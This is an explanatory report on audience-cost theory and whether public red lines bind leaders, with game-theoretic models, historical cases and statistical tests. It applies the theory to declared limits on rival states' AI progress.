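# Audience costs and whether public red lines bind leaders

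## What audience costs and public red lines are

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for threatening another country in public and then not following through. Audience-cost theory is the claim that this damage makes public threats believable, because a leader who would suffer for backing down is less likely to do so, and the other side knows it. The claim took its modern form when James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled crises as contests in which retreating does a leader more political damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. Political scientists have argued about it ever since, mostly in the context of troops, ultimatums and wars. The theory also bears on the newer question of whether a president who declared in public that a rival country's AI must not pass some level would have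 to act when the rival passed it. Policy proposals already rely on such threats. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme from 2025, states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

### Why threats are hard to believe

Carrying out a serious threat usually hurts the country that made it. An attack on a rival's data centres invites retaliation, and an embargo reduces the embargoing country's own trade. The rival can see this, and can also see that once it has done the forbidden thing, the threat has already failed and carrying it out would still hurt the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that someone who makes such a threat "has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after". A state's resolve is its willingness to fight rather than concede the issue. Words alone are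 little evidence of resolve, because an irresolute government can say the same things as a resolute one.

Schelling argued that a bargainer can make a firm position credible by deliberately and publicly giving up the freedom to retreat. He imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so the buyer gains nothing by sounding firm. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

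Governments rarely have such bets on offer, but Schelling thought that public opinion could serve the same purpose. Negotiators make public statements that stir up opinion at home until it permits no concession. If they can arrange for critics to call every small concession appeasement, they can no longer concede. This works only where people can see both the original position and the final outcome. It is also dangerous, because both sides may bind themselves to incompatible positions, or one side may demand more than the other can give.

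Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, later distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a cost they bear only if they back down, for example by making a public vow. They sink costs by spending something now, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. A speech that sets a limit on a rival's AI is almost entirely hand-tying, because giving it takes very few resources.

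### The price of the threat and the price of the loss

Strictly defined, an audience cost is the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and not carrying it out, beyond the loss from conceding the issue itself. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, trace this distinction to Fearon's original article. The loss from conceding the issue is the same whether the leader concedes early or late, loudly or quietly. The crisis adds further losses, including audience costs.

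Suppose a neighbouring state seizes a small island. A president who has never mentioned the island does not respond, and loses 6 points of public approval. A president who swore on television to send the navy, and then does not respond, loses 15. The audience cost is the 9-point difference, which is the additional approval lost for breaking the promise.

Suppose next that sending the navy would mean a loss of 12 points, in casualties and money. The silent president keeps the fleet in port, because backing down would lose only 6 points. The president who made the speech sends it, because backing down would lose 15. This is called lock-in, when backing down has become worse for a leader than enforcing the threat. If the neighbour can work this out in advance, it leaves the island alone.

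The subtraction matters because much of what looks like an audience cost may be something else. Snyder and Borghard point out that a leader who fails to resist an encroachment can lose standing at home without having threatened anything. They also note that where the public was hawkish from the start, the penalty for bluffing is hard to tell from the penalty for defying the public. Similarly, voters who already feared a rival's AI might punish a president for inaction with or without a declared limit, and only any extra anger at the president for breaking their word would count as an audience cost.

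### Crisis threats, standing limits and vague warnings

A red line is a publicly declared limit on another state's conduct, with a stated or implied response if that state crosses it. In *Thin Red Lines*, a study of Israeli and American warnings to Syria and Iran, Guzansky (2013) compares a red line to a tripwire and also counts tacit warnings as red lines. This report excludes tacit warnings because an audience cannot punish a leader over a warning it never heard.

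Some red lines are threats that a government makes during a crisis to stop an opponent who seems about to act. Others are standing limits that a government declares long before anyone approaches them. In *Crossing the Red Line*, Robinson, Diehl and Pack call the first kind immediate deterrence, which is meant to head off an urgent threat, and the second general deterrence, which is meant to prevent such threats from arising. They add that a deterrent line tends to stay in place indefinitely, whereas a demand for change usually comes with a deadline.

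A limit on a rival's AI would most likely be a standing limit, and a theory of crises may not apply to it. In Fearon's model, leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down rises as the public watches. The public doesn't watch a standing limit that way. Years may pass before a rival reaches it, and by then the president who declared it may have left office and voters may have forgotten the speech.

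Governments keep some warnings vague on purpose. In April 2021 Vladimir Putin warned other countries not to cross Russia's red line. ZNetwork's *Whose Red Lines* quotes him as saying of its position, "we will decide ourselves in each specific case". Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, report that Robert Malley, the Biden administration's envoy for Iran, said the United States would not sit idly by if Iran's nuclear advances came "too close for comfort". Those advances are gradual, and his warning set no numerical threshold for them.

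Guzansky describes a trade-off in which a red line that is too vague is not credible, while a sharp one is more credible but harder to abandon. Snyder and Borghard think leaders nearly always choose the flexibility of a vague line. They cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case of a threat that created a commitment the threatener did not already have. If a warning does not specify what will happen, when, and in response to what, the public has little to hold the leader to, so the audience cost is smaller. The target may also cross a vague line without noticing.

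### When the limit is a quantity

An invasion is a single act that both publics see on the same day. AI progress has no equally clear event, because the measures a government might use to set a limit can all rise gradually. These include training compute (the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model), the score on some test of capability, and the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves.

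Suppose that the neighbour, instead of seizing the island, lets its citizens settle there a few at a time, and the president has vowed to send the navy if more than 100 arrive. The 101st arrival changes hardly anything, so the president loses almost nothing on the issue itself that day by letting it pass. That leaves only the audience cost of 9 points in favour of sending the navy, which is less than the 12 points against. The president does nothing, and can reason the same way about the 102nd. (A far-sighted public might punish the president for the whole series of arrivals rather than the last one, which would change the answer.) A rival that understands this can use salami tactics, advancing by steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response.

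Schelling wrote that in wage bargaining it is hard to believe anyone is unshakeably committed to $2.07½, when $2.02¼ would seem just as reasonable. A numerical scale has few natural stopping points apart from round numbers, so he thought a convincing commitment usually has to be qualitative and rest on a principle. By that reasoning, a limit on "AI that builds its successor without human help" would be firmer than a limit at 40 per cent of research work. Yet Schelling also wanted a threat to leave as little room for judgment as possible. If its terms are loose, the target will realise that when the moment comes both sides would rather find that no violation has occurred. A number leaves less room for that argument, but it looks arbitrary, so a government can move it without seeming to give up a principle.

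Schelling's method of binding oneself through publicity also fails when outsiders cannot observe the outcome. Voters cannot observe how much research AI does inside a foreign laboratory, so they would depend on estimates from their own government, which has a reason to interpret them as showing that its red line has not been crossed.

It is also hard to decide where to draw a red line. Robinson and colleagues describe this problem for nuclear programmes, where most of the technology has civilian uses. Drawing the line early catches states that may not want a bomb, while drawing it late lets a state acquire nearly everything it needs to build one. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) asks whether holding the line means freezing nuclear progress or allowing more of it in some circumstances. Guzansky warns that if the limit is precise, the target learns exactly how far it may go and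 may conclude that the threatener accepts everything below it.

For acts that are a matter of degree, Schelling recommended attaching a small penalty to each increment instead of setting a single critical point. That way, no single penalty is too painful for the threatener to carry out, and the first few make the rest believable. In his example, a man who would kick a dog should face a modest punishment for every step he takes towards it. This requires a penalty that can be imposed in small amounts, which may be possible with export controls but not with a missile strike.

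### Two predictions

If the president has declared the limit and the rival is approaching it, one prediction is lock-in. The declaration has made retreat so politically damaging at home that the president will enforce the limit, and the rival, foreseeing this, either stops short or enters a confrontation that neither side would have chosen beforehand. The rival may also misjudge the situation or not care. Altman and Powers (2022) note in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can simply ignore a declared line.

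The other prediction is redefinition, which means changing what a declared limit covers, or what counts as crossing it, to avoid an open retreat. For example, the president could say that the limit always referred to military systems, or that the test was flawed and a better one puts the rival below the mark. Schelling called this a "rationalized reinterpretation" of the commitment. He also noticed that once a threat has failed to deter, both parties have an interest in undoing it, so the rival may well help with the wording. But if the rival can see the loophole from the start, the line is less of a deterrent.

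Erdem's *The trouble with red lines* quotes Sir Peter Westmacott, a former British ambassador to Washington, making both predictions. Westmacott said that red lines blur easily, but that whoever draws one comes under pressure to act when somebody crosses it, even if circumstances have changed.

Israel's red lines on Iran's nuclear program blurred in this way, according to Guzansky. In 2003 Israel's limit was Iranian mastery of the technology for enriching uranium. After Iran mastered it, Israel moved the limit to the start of actual enrichment, and once that began, to a certain number of centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. Later the limit was the opening of an underground plant at Fordow, and after that, in Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's version, a stock of low-enriched uranium large enough to make one bomb if enriched further. Israel named no specific punishment for crossing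 any of these limits, and no Israeli strike on Iran had followed by mid-2013, when the account ends.

Netanyahu's red line is an ambiguous case. Iran did stay below it by turning some of its uranium into reactor fuel, and Guzansky allows that Iran may have done this out of caution in the face of the threat as well as to get around the line. He also suspects that Israel meant the warnings partly for Washington and other capitals, where they had considerable success. He describes damage to Israel's credibility abroad but does not report whether its leaders faced political costs at home, which are the costs the theory is about.

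### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Statistics on past disputes can show whether governments with stronger domestic audiences get their way more often. Partell and Palmer's *Audience costs and interstate crises* tested Fearon's hypotheses this way, using data on militarised disputes. Statistics are less useful for explaining why these governments succeed. Snyder and Borghard note that democracies might do well because they are more transparent or make better policy. There is also a selection effect, because leaders who expect to be punished for empty threats avoid making them, so researchers can rarely observe the punishment.

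Survey experiments avoid this problem by using an invented empty threat. Researchers tell one random group of people about a leader who threatened and backed down, tell another about a leader who stayed out from the beginning, and compare approval. This is the subtraction of 6 from 15 in the island example, so experiments measure the audience cost exactly as defined. But the leader is imaginary, and the answers cannot show whether real presidents fear the penalty or whether foreign governments notice it.

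Finding out whether audience costs influenced a leader's decision requires records of actual crises that show what leaders told their advisers and how the other side interpreted the threat. Snyder and Borghard studied crises since 1945 this way and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Histories come closest to showing leaders' motives, but they cover few cases and rely on papers that may leave out whatever everyone in the room took for granted.

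The cases most similar in form to a limit on AI are standing limits that rivals crossed gradually. The most similar in subject are those in which AI companies reached limits they had set for themselves, although a company answers to no electorate. Both sets of cases are biased. As Robinson and colleagues observe, when a rival never crosses a line, the line was not necessarily the reason. The most informative cases are therefore those in which someone crossed, and a collection of those will make red lines look weaker than they may be.

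## Fearon's model and the conditions it needs

In Fearon's 1994 model, two states want the same thing and each hopes the other will give up first, a contest game theorists call a war of attrition. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the model's rules and changes one important assumption.

### Two states and one prize

Two states dispute a prize, such as a piece of territory, worth v to each. At every moment each state chooses whether to escalate, quit or attack. Escalating means little more than keeping the public confrontation going. If one state quits, the other takes the whole prize. If either attacks, there is a war and each state gets −w, where w is what it expects to lose by fighting minus what it expects to gain.

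A state that quits at time t also incurs an audience cost of c times t, which rises steadily from zero. The value of c is larger where the domestic audience punishes retreat more. Time here measures how far the crisis has escalated, so it need not match calendar time.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and war would cost each state 6. Audience costs rise by 2 per unit of time in state 1 and by 1 in state 2. State 1 loses 2 if it quits at time 1 and 4 if it quits at time 2. At time 3 it would lose 6, the same as by fighting, and after that it would rather attack than quit. This point, called lock-in, comes at t = w/c, where w is the cost of war and c is the rate at which audience costs rise. State 2 reaches it only at time 6.

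If both governments know all these numbers, there is no crisis. State 2 can see that state 1 will stop being willing to quit at time 3. State 2 would still be willing to quit then, because it would lose 3 by quitting and 6 by going to war. But it does better to quit at time 0, when it loses nothing. State 1 therefore gets the prize without a confrontation, because audience costs would have made it unwilling to quit earlier in the crisis than they would have made state 2.

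### How escalation reveals resolve

That version explains why a state might give way, but not why crises happen. Fearon therefore assumed that each government knows how much war would harm it but can only guess how much war would harm its rival.

If each state has a pool of possible governments with war costs spread evenly from 0 to 15, and the other numbers stay the same, then no one quits after time 5 in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. State 1's audience cost for quitting at time 5 is 10, so its governments with war costs below 10, two thirds of the pool, hold out and fight if necessary. State 2's audience cost at that time is only 5, so only a third of its pool holds out.

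Another third of state 2's pool concedes at time 0. The remaining third on each side is bluffing, and these governments escalate for a while and then quit, unless the rival quits first. They drop out gradually, so each side learns from the other's persistence. Before the crisis, state 1 thinks there is a one-in-three chance that state 2 would fight rather than yield. If state 2 does not concede at the outset, the chance rises to one in two. If it keeps holding out, the chance reaches three in four by time 2.5 and 100 percent by time 5.

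Neither side quits with probability 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22 per cent. Each government then learns that the other will fight, but too late, because quitting has become worse than fighting for both. At time 0, either would have preferred giving up the prize to fighting a war. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (2006), remarks that the solution to being unable to signal resolve can be worse than the problem itself.

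Higher audience costs may also discourage governments from starting disputes, so they do not necessarily make war more common overall. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated that in 80 per cent of pairs of countries, raising both sides' audience costs equally would make peace more likely in the long run. They inferred the size of these costs from a model, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

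Fearon concluded from his game that publicly known military strength and interests have no direct effect once a crisis begins, because both governments knew about them beforehand. He also concluded that the state with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

### When a stronger audience is a handicap

Özyurt shows that this second conclusion depends on where stubbornness comes from. In Fearon's game, a government holds out only if war would cost it less than the audience cost of quitting, so a stronger audience makes it more likely to hold out. In Özyurt's version, each state has a probability z of being resolved, meaning it will never quit, whatever war would cost. For example, its leader may believe that domestic institutions would refuse to ratify a concession. Otherwise the state is flexible, and bluffs or quits depending on which serves it better. Whether a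 state is resolved is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on its cost of war, which is the only assumption that differs from Fearon's.

A flexible state that keeps waiting has some chance of winning the prize, but will face higher audience costs if it quits later. In equilibrium, these two effects exactly balance, which determines how fast the rival must be quitting. State 1's audience costs rise faster, so it will wait only if state 2 is quitting at a higher rate. With the numbers above, state 2 starts by quitting at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and state 1 at 0.1.

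Write Q(t) for the probability that a state has quit by time t. Özyurt's Proposition 1 gives

Q₁(t) = 1 − (1 − Q₁(0)) × v/(v + c₂t)

Q₂(t) = 1 − (1 − Q₂(0)) × v/(v + c₁t)

At most one of the two states concedes at time 0 with any probability. All quitting stops at some time no later than w/c₁, which is 3 here, when state 1 locks in. If it stops before then, every flexible government on both sides has quit. If it stops exactly at 3, every flexible government of state 2 has quit, but some flexible governments of state 1 may remain and attack. (The same two formulas give the end point of 5 in the earlier example.)

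First let z be 0.1, so that few governments are stubborn, and suppose quitting stops at time 3. State 2 must have quit by then with probability 0.9, so (1 − Q₂(0)) × 10/16 has to equal 0.1. State 2 therefore concedes at once with probability Q₂(0) = 0.84, and state 1 never concedes at once. State 1 quits by time 3 with probability 1 − 10/13, or 0.23, which is below 0.9 as the proposition requires. Quitting could not stop any earlier, because at these rates the state that does not concede at the outset would need until time 45 or later to have quit with probability 0.9.

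Now let z be 0.7. If quitting stopped at time 3, (1 − Q₂(0)) × 10/16 would have to equal 0.7, and 1 − Q₂(0) would be 1.12, which is impossible for a probability. Quitting must therefore stop earlier. If state 2 does not concede at time 0, its flexible governments have all quit when 10/(10 + 2t) falls to 0.7, at t = 15/7, or about 2.14. State 1's flexible governments must all have quit by the same moment, so (1 − Q₁(0)) × 10/12.14 must equal 0.7, which makes Q₁(0) 0.15. This time state 1, which has the stronger audience, concedes at time 0 with probability 0.15, and state 2 never concedes then.

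When few governments are stubborn, state 1 has the advantage because it locks in first. When most are stubborn, a state that holds out even briefly convinces its rival that it will never quit, before either state locks in. State 2 does this better because its bluffers quit faster, which makes holding out stronger evidence that it isn't bluffing. The advantage shifts to state 2 where v/w equals z/(1 − z), which is at z = 0.625 in the example. If war cost 30 instead of 6, the shift would come at z = 0.25, so a strong audience is more likely to be a handicap when war would be very costly compared with the prize.

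The reversal is fairly mild. A flexible state 2 can expect to gain 1.5 from the crisis when z is 0.7, whereas a flexible state 1 can expect to gain 8.4 when z is 0.1. The result also requires both states to be equally likely to be stubborn. Özyurt's example of a resolved leader is one whose concessions would not be ratified at home, and that seems more likely in the state with the stronger domestic audience. If so, state 1 might regain its advantage.

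Özyurt also considers audience costs of d + ct, where d is fixed from the start and ct grows over time. If two states' costs rise at the same rate, the one with the larger d always has the advantage. He suggests that d could stand for money spent on mobilising troops, but in his equations only the state that backs down incurs d, so a solemn public vow is a better example. A leader who would be embarrassed by backing down even on the first day therefore gains an advantage more reliably than one whose embarrassment would build up during the crisis.

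### Why leaders should not bluff

Some governments in Fearon's 1994 game bluff and get caught. In his 1997 article, he distinguished tying hands from sinking costs and found that leaders never bluff by either method in equilibrium.

Slantchev's *Military Threats* explains the reasoning for sunk costs. Suppose that only a government that values an island at 6 or more would fight for it. If such a government spends 6 on a display of force, a government that values the island at 4 would not copy it, because it would lose money even if the rival gave way immediately. The rival therefore concludes that the threat is genuine. A smaller display would leave doubts and encourage resistance, while a larger one would waste money, because the rival only needs to know whether the government would fight. This is why Fearon wrote that leaders signal "all or nothing".

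A vow works differently because it changes what the leader will want to do later. If the vow is strong enough to cause lock-in, the leader is no longer bluffing, but a weaker vow gives the rival reason to suspect that he wanted a way out.

Yet governments make half-hearted threats and retreat from them, as Israel did over Iran's enrichment programme. Slantchev shows that some bluffing can persist in the sunk-cost game if nobody values the prize highly enough to pay for a fully convincing signal, but this does not explain why a leader would make a vague vow. Leaders may value the option to back down more than the model allows.

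### Five premises

In a reply to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who doubted that audience costs had much influence on real crises, Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, listed what Fearon's 1994 argument takes for granted:

1. A leader who backs down in a crisis suffers costs beyond those of conceding the issue.
2. These costs increase as the crisis escalates.
3. They can become so large that the leader prefers war to conceding.
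4. The leader has no other way of coercing the opponent.
5. Trying to coerce the opponent does not make it more costly for the opponent to concede.

The game also has only two players, who never deal with each other again. Slantchev thinks all five premises might be necessary. Fearon assumed audience costs exist and worked out what would follow, without trying to explain where they come from. Slantchev counts this as a strength as well as a weakness, because anyone who finds a mechanism that produces such costs can use Fearon's conclusions without further work.

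### Why voters would punish a retreat

Fearon offered two reasons why a leader would be punished for retreating. First, political opponents would deplore the loss of international credibility and honour. Second, voters benefit from having a leader who can make believable threats, so if they could write the leader's employment contract, they would include a penalty for escalating and then backing down.

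Kenneth Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, objected that bluffing is sometimes a good strategy and asked why voters would punish a leader for getting caught. Slantchev adds that voters who would like to commit themselves to a penalty may have no reason to impose it once the crisis is over. If they and the leader want the same things, the leader took the risks they would have taken, and removing him achieves nothing. They could have a reason to punish him if they minded the retreat more than he did, but Slantchev thinks this is rare, since public pressure during a crisis more often opposes using force.

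The penalty is therefore probably credible only if voters learn something from the retreat that makes them want a different leader. Alastair Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, proposed that they learn about the leader's competence. Competent leaders get better results when they carry out their threats, so only a leader who expects to do badly would back down. Voters who see a leader back down conclude that he is incompetent and replace him.

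Slantchev objects that no leader in Smith's equilibrium breaks a threat, because the less competent leaders do not make any. Smith therefore had to assume what voters would think of a broken threat. Smith's argument also implies that bluffing is never the best policy, whereas in Fearon's game it sometimes is.

Schultz suggested in 1998 that threats may not need audience costs. An opposition party that wants to win office can reveal through its behaviour whether the government is resolved, and a foreign rival can watch both parties. According to Slantchev, this explanation still assumes that voters give credit and blame based on how the policy turned out.

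In Slantchev's model, a leader and an opposition know whether a policy is good, but citizens do not. The leader can continue or repeal the policy, and can repress the opposition if it speaks out. In autocracies, the opposition is too frightened to reveal bad policies. In democracies, it is free to say anything that might win votes, so citizens learn little from what it says. Politicians' behaviour informs citizens well enough to produce audience costs only in regimes between these extremes, and only under fairly restrictive conditions.

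In the model, a free press reports success or failure and is right more often than wrong. Citizens of a democracy can then learn enough to punish a leader, even if the press is somewhat biased, as long as politicians cannot easily manipulate it.

However, Slantchev defines audience costs more broadly than the penalty for an empty threat. For him, they are the fall in a leader's chance of staying in office when citizens learn something unfavourable. His model has no foreign state, and a leader could incur these costs for any bad policy, whether or not it involved a threat.

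Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, returned to the idea of an employment contract and asked which terms would be best for voters. In their model, a leader privately learns how likely the country is to win a war and decides whether to demand more from a foreign state. The foreign state offers a settlement or goes to war, and the leader can accept an offer or fight. Voters set the contract's terms, which are the probabilities of keeping the leader in office if the leader stays out, settles or fights.

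They found that voters should always treat a leader who starts a crisis and then settles worse than one who stays out. If only leaders with good prospects in war started crises, the foreign state would make generous offers, which would tempt leaders with poor prospects to start crises too. Punishing leaders who settle discourages those with poor prospects from doing this, and voters benefit even though they do not care about consistency for its own sake.

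Whether voters should also punish settling compared with fighting depends partly on the cost of war. If the total cost is low, they should treat settling more favorably than fighting, because the leader is already too willing to fight. If the cost is high, they should treat settling less favorably than fighting. This strengthens the leader's bargaining position, and there is no war in the resulting equilibrium.

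This matters for interpreting survey experiments, which usually compare backing down with staying out, while lock-in depends on how backing down compares with fighting. The president in the earlier island example sends the navy because backing down would be worse than fighting, not just worse than having stayed silent. An experiment could find a real penalty for empty threats that was still too small to make any leader go to war.

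Ashworth and Ramsay do not answer Slantchev's objection about credibility. Voters in their model follow a rule they chose before the crisis, though nothing in the model makes them stick to it afterward.

### Whether the costs grow, and how large they get

Escalation reveals resolve in Fearon's game because the penalty for backing down grows steadily. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, question this on the basis of experiments by Michael Tomz. Tomz found that the penalty was larger once fighting had begun, but he found no evidence that earlier displays of force increased it. Trager and Vavreck infer that models in which leaders build up audience costs step by step do not represent crisis bargaining well.

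By Özyurt's formulas, if the penalty for backing down stays the same until war begins, bluffers have no reason to drop out over time, and waiting reveals nothing. A leader could still be locked in, but only if the penalty was already larger than the cost of war on the first day of the crisis.

A longer draft of Slantchev's reply, *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, describes the only mechanism he knows of that would make the costs grow. The public may become more belligerent as the crisis goes on, partly because leaders try to win support for a firm position. Backing down then becomes more costly because it goes against what voters want. This would have the same effect in Fearon's equations, but the cost doesn't come from breaking a promise, and a leader who had made no threat might face it too. In the same draft, Slantchev doubts that leaders can, in practice, raise domestic costs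 enough to make war preferable.

### Soldiers as well as speeches

Fearon treated mobilisation mainly as an expense, and thought the expense was usually too small to show resolve. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2004), Slantchev argues that mobilising also ties a leader's hands, because it makes victory more likely and so improves what the leader can expect from war. In the first example above, suppose state 1 mobilises and its cost of war falls from 6 to 3. It now locks in at time 1.5 instead of time 3, although its audience is no stronger. If mobilising led it to expect a net gain from war, it would be committed even without an audience.

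Commitment by these means does not depend on having voters, so an autocracy can use it as well as a democracy. It also carries a similar danger, because in Slantchev's model each side may mobilise enough to become willing to fight but not enough to make the other give way. They then go to war even though neither is still uncertain about the other. Their earlier uncertainty matters only because it led them to commit so many forces.

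### When a private threat works better

A public threat also reaches people in the other country. Fearon noted that in 1755 Britain's open troop movements made it harder for the French government to back down. Suppose that state 1's speeches anger people in state 2 so much that state 2's audience costs rise by 3 per unit of time instead of 1. State 2 would then lock in at time 2, before state 1 does at time 3, and if both governments knew this, state 1 would concede.

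*Efficient Secrecy* (Shuhei Kurizaki, 2007) models leaders who choose between a public threat, which creates audience costs on both sides, and a private one, which creates none. In Slantchev's summary, the risks of going public lead some leaders to keep their threats private. They may not win large concessions that way, but an opponent who does not have to justify the outcome to the public is also easier to satisfy.

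Slantchev gives the border dispute between India and China as an example of how publicity can make compromise harder. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, kept the negotiations secret for years until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The public outcry was so strong that his government refused the concessions China wanted and began pushing forward at the border. China concluded that Nehru could no longer compromise, and attacked in 1962. Slantchev believes the two governments might have settled the dispute in private.

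A government that declares a red line can no longer keep that threat private. It can still negotiate quietly about what happens after a crossing, but the rival's public already knows that its government is under threat.

### Limits declared years in advance

Fearon's game begins when the public confrontation does, so nothing escalates between a government's declaration of a red line and a rival's crossing of it. If audience costs come only from escalation, they are still close to zero when the rival crosses the line, and the government can back down with almost no penalty. If the declaration itself created a fixed cost, like d in Özyurt's extension, the government starts from a stronger position, provided that voters still remember what it said. Fearon's model does not establish which case is more realistic.

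Fearon's model also assumes that when one side quits, the other gets the whole prize and the game ends. This assumption fits poorly when a rival's AI is gradually improving, because the rival takes the prize a little at a time. The model becomes more relevant if the threatening government responds to a crossed red line by publicly demanding that the rival stop or reverse course. The confrontation can then escalate, and the audience costs of retreating may rise the longer it lasts.

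### Democracy as a working hypothesis

The game predicts that the state with the larger c is more likely to prevail. The best-known claim associated with the theory, that democracies can make more believable threats than autocracies, also requires democracies to have a larger c. Fearon called this a "plausible working hypothesis".

Autocrats could also plausibly face stronger audiences than democratic leaders do. Voters can remove a democratic leader fairly easily, but an autocrat who loses power may suffer something much worse than losing his job. Slantchev points out that harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of being punished, so the two leaders may face similar risks overall. If democracies had no advantage in disputes, that could mean either that Fearon's game is wrong or that democracies don't have the stronger audiences.

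## What records of past disputes show

Fearon's theory is hard to test by looking at what happened at home to leaders who broke public threats. Leaders who expect severe punishment avoid making empty threats, so a sample of broken threats would mostly include leaders who had little to fear. Most researchers have instead compared how democracies and autocracies fare in disputes, assuming that democratic leaders face greater punishment at home for backing down.

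### Why severe punishment is seldom seen

Suppose 100 leaders are each considering a bluff. If the rival gives way, the leader gains approval, with the possible gains spread evenly across the leaders from 0 to 20 points. If the rival calls the bluff, the leader backs down and suffers a fixed penalty. The two outcomes are equally likely, so a leader will bluff only if the possible gain is larger than the penalty.

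If the penalty is 4 points, 80 leaders bluff and about 40 get caught. If it is 16 points, only 20 bluff and about 10 get caught. If it is more than 20 points, nobody bluffs, and a historian looking for punished leaders will not find any, even though these voters would have punished bluffing most severely.

The punishments that occur are also milder than the average penalty leaders face. Suppose half the leaders face a penalty of 4 and the other half a penalty of 16, for an average of 10. If about 20 leaders from the lenient countries get caught but only 5 from the strict ones, the average penalty among those caught is 6.4. Kenneth Schultz made this argument in 2001. *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* (Gibler and Hutchison, 2013) summarises it as the claim that the audience costs researchers observe differ systematically from those leaders face. Crisman-Cox and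 Gibilisco note in their summary of *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science.

The theory can still be refuted despite the selection effect. If voters didn't care about broken threats, the penalty in the example would be zero, all 100 leaders would bluff, and about 50 would get caught and suffer no political damage. Many such cases would therefore be evidence against the theory. A scarcity of broken threats would be harder to interpret, because leaders might also avoid bluffing to protect their reputation abroad.

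### The early case for a democratic advantage

According to Gibler and Hutchison, Eyerman and Hart (1996) were the first to test Fearon's argument with data. They used a sample from SHERFACS, a conflict management dataset, and several measures of democratic institutions, and found that states behaved in conflicts much as Fearon expected.

Partell and Palmer measured the strength of a leader's audience by the formal constraints on the executive, and examined which side did better in militarised disputes. Their results mostly supported Fearon. However, they found that the two sides' relative capabilities affected the outcome, whereas in Fearon's game publicly known strength has no direct effect once a crisis begins.

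Schultz (2001) studied how targets responded in the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which covers threats, displays and uses of force between states since 1816. He counted a dispute as reciprocated if the target took some military action in return. If targets believe threats from democracies more readily, they should reciprocate less often when the challenger is a democracy, and Schultz found that they did.

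Gibler and Hutchison reran this test on 2,325 cases from 1816 to 2001. By their estimate, if a non-democratic target resisted a non-democratic challenger half the time, it would resist an otherwise similar democratic challenger about 43 per cent of the time. That advantage is modest, and its margin of error only just excluded zero.

They then adjusted for the type of dispute, because some types are reciprocated almost automatically, whoever starts them. The dataset's rules count every armed clash as reciprocated, and every war in it was reciprocated. Occupations tend to go unanswered, sometimes because the target can't respond. When Italy occupied some French land in 1940, France was defending itself against Germany. With controls for clashes, occupations and seizures, the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate only moved from 43 to 44 per cent, with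 a slightly wider margin of error, so the result is weak evidence that the advantage had never existed.

Their stronger objection is that voters care most about threats to their own territory, which democracies rarely face. Democratic leaders can therefore choose disputes they expect to win easily, often over issues that most voters ignore. When the researchers separated territorial disputes from the rest, the 43 per cent became about 54 per cent for territorial disputes and about 39 per cent for the others. So the democratic advantage appears only where, on their account, voters care least, which is the opposite of what audience-cost theory predicts. Leaders choosing easy disputes would explain this pattern, but the regression cannot show that they did.

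### Autocrats who have audiences

The political scientist Jessica Weeks (2008) objected to treating all autocracies alike. Many autocrats fear their own colleagues, even if they rarely fear voters. She argued that an autocrat has an effective audience if powerful insiders are able and willing to remove him and foreign governments can see this. The insiders must also disapprove of backing down, but Weeks saw no reason to think they would mind it less than voters do.

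Insiders find it hard to organise against a leader who controls the secret police, and they have little reason to do so if they would lose their own positions too. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, so Soviet officials could plot against him without his finding out. They removed him in 1964, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo, and foreign governments had no reason to think his colleagues could punish him for anything.

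Weeks classified autocracies mainly by using yes-or-no questions that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had answered for each regime, such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether high office depends on his favour. The answers distinguish personalist dictatorships, such as Kim's, from single-party and military regimes. Weeks counted any hybrid with a personalist element as personalist. She also separated monarchies in which the ruling family governs together from those in which the king rules alone. She put regimes less than three years old, whether democratic or not, in separate categories because outsiders can't yet tell who could remove the leader.

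Weeks applied this scheme to disputes between 1946 and 1999. When she lumped all autocracies together, democratic challengers met less resistance, as Schultz had found. When she separated them, most of the difference disappeared. After controls for power, alliances, distance and the issue in dispute, her model predicted these chances that a target would resist:

| Challenger's regime | Predicted chance of resistance |
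|---|---|
| Stable democracy, single-party regime or family-run monarchy | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

The results are very uncertain. Military regimes, for example, may do as well as democracies or clearly worse. But Schultz's theory that opposition parties reveal a government's resolve doesn't easily explain the single-party result, because single-party regimes usually ban opposition parties. That result is easier to explain if party officials can punish the leader.

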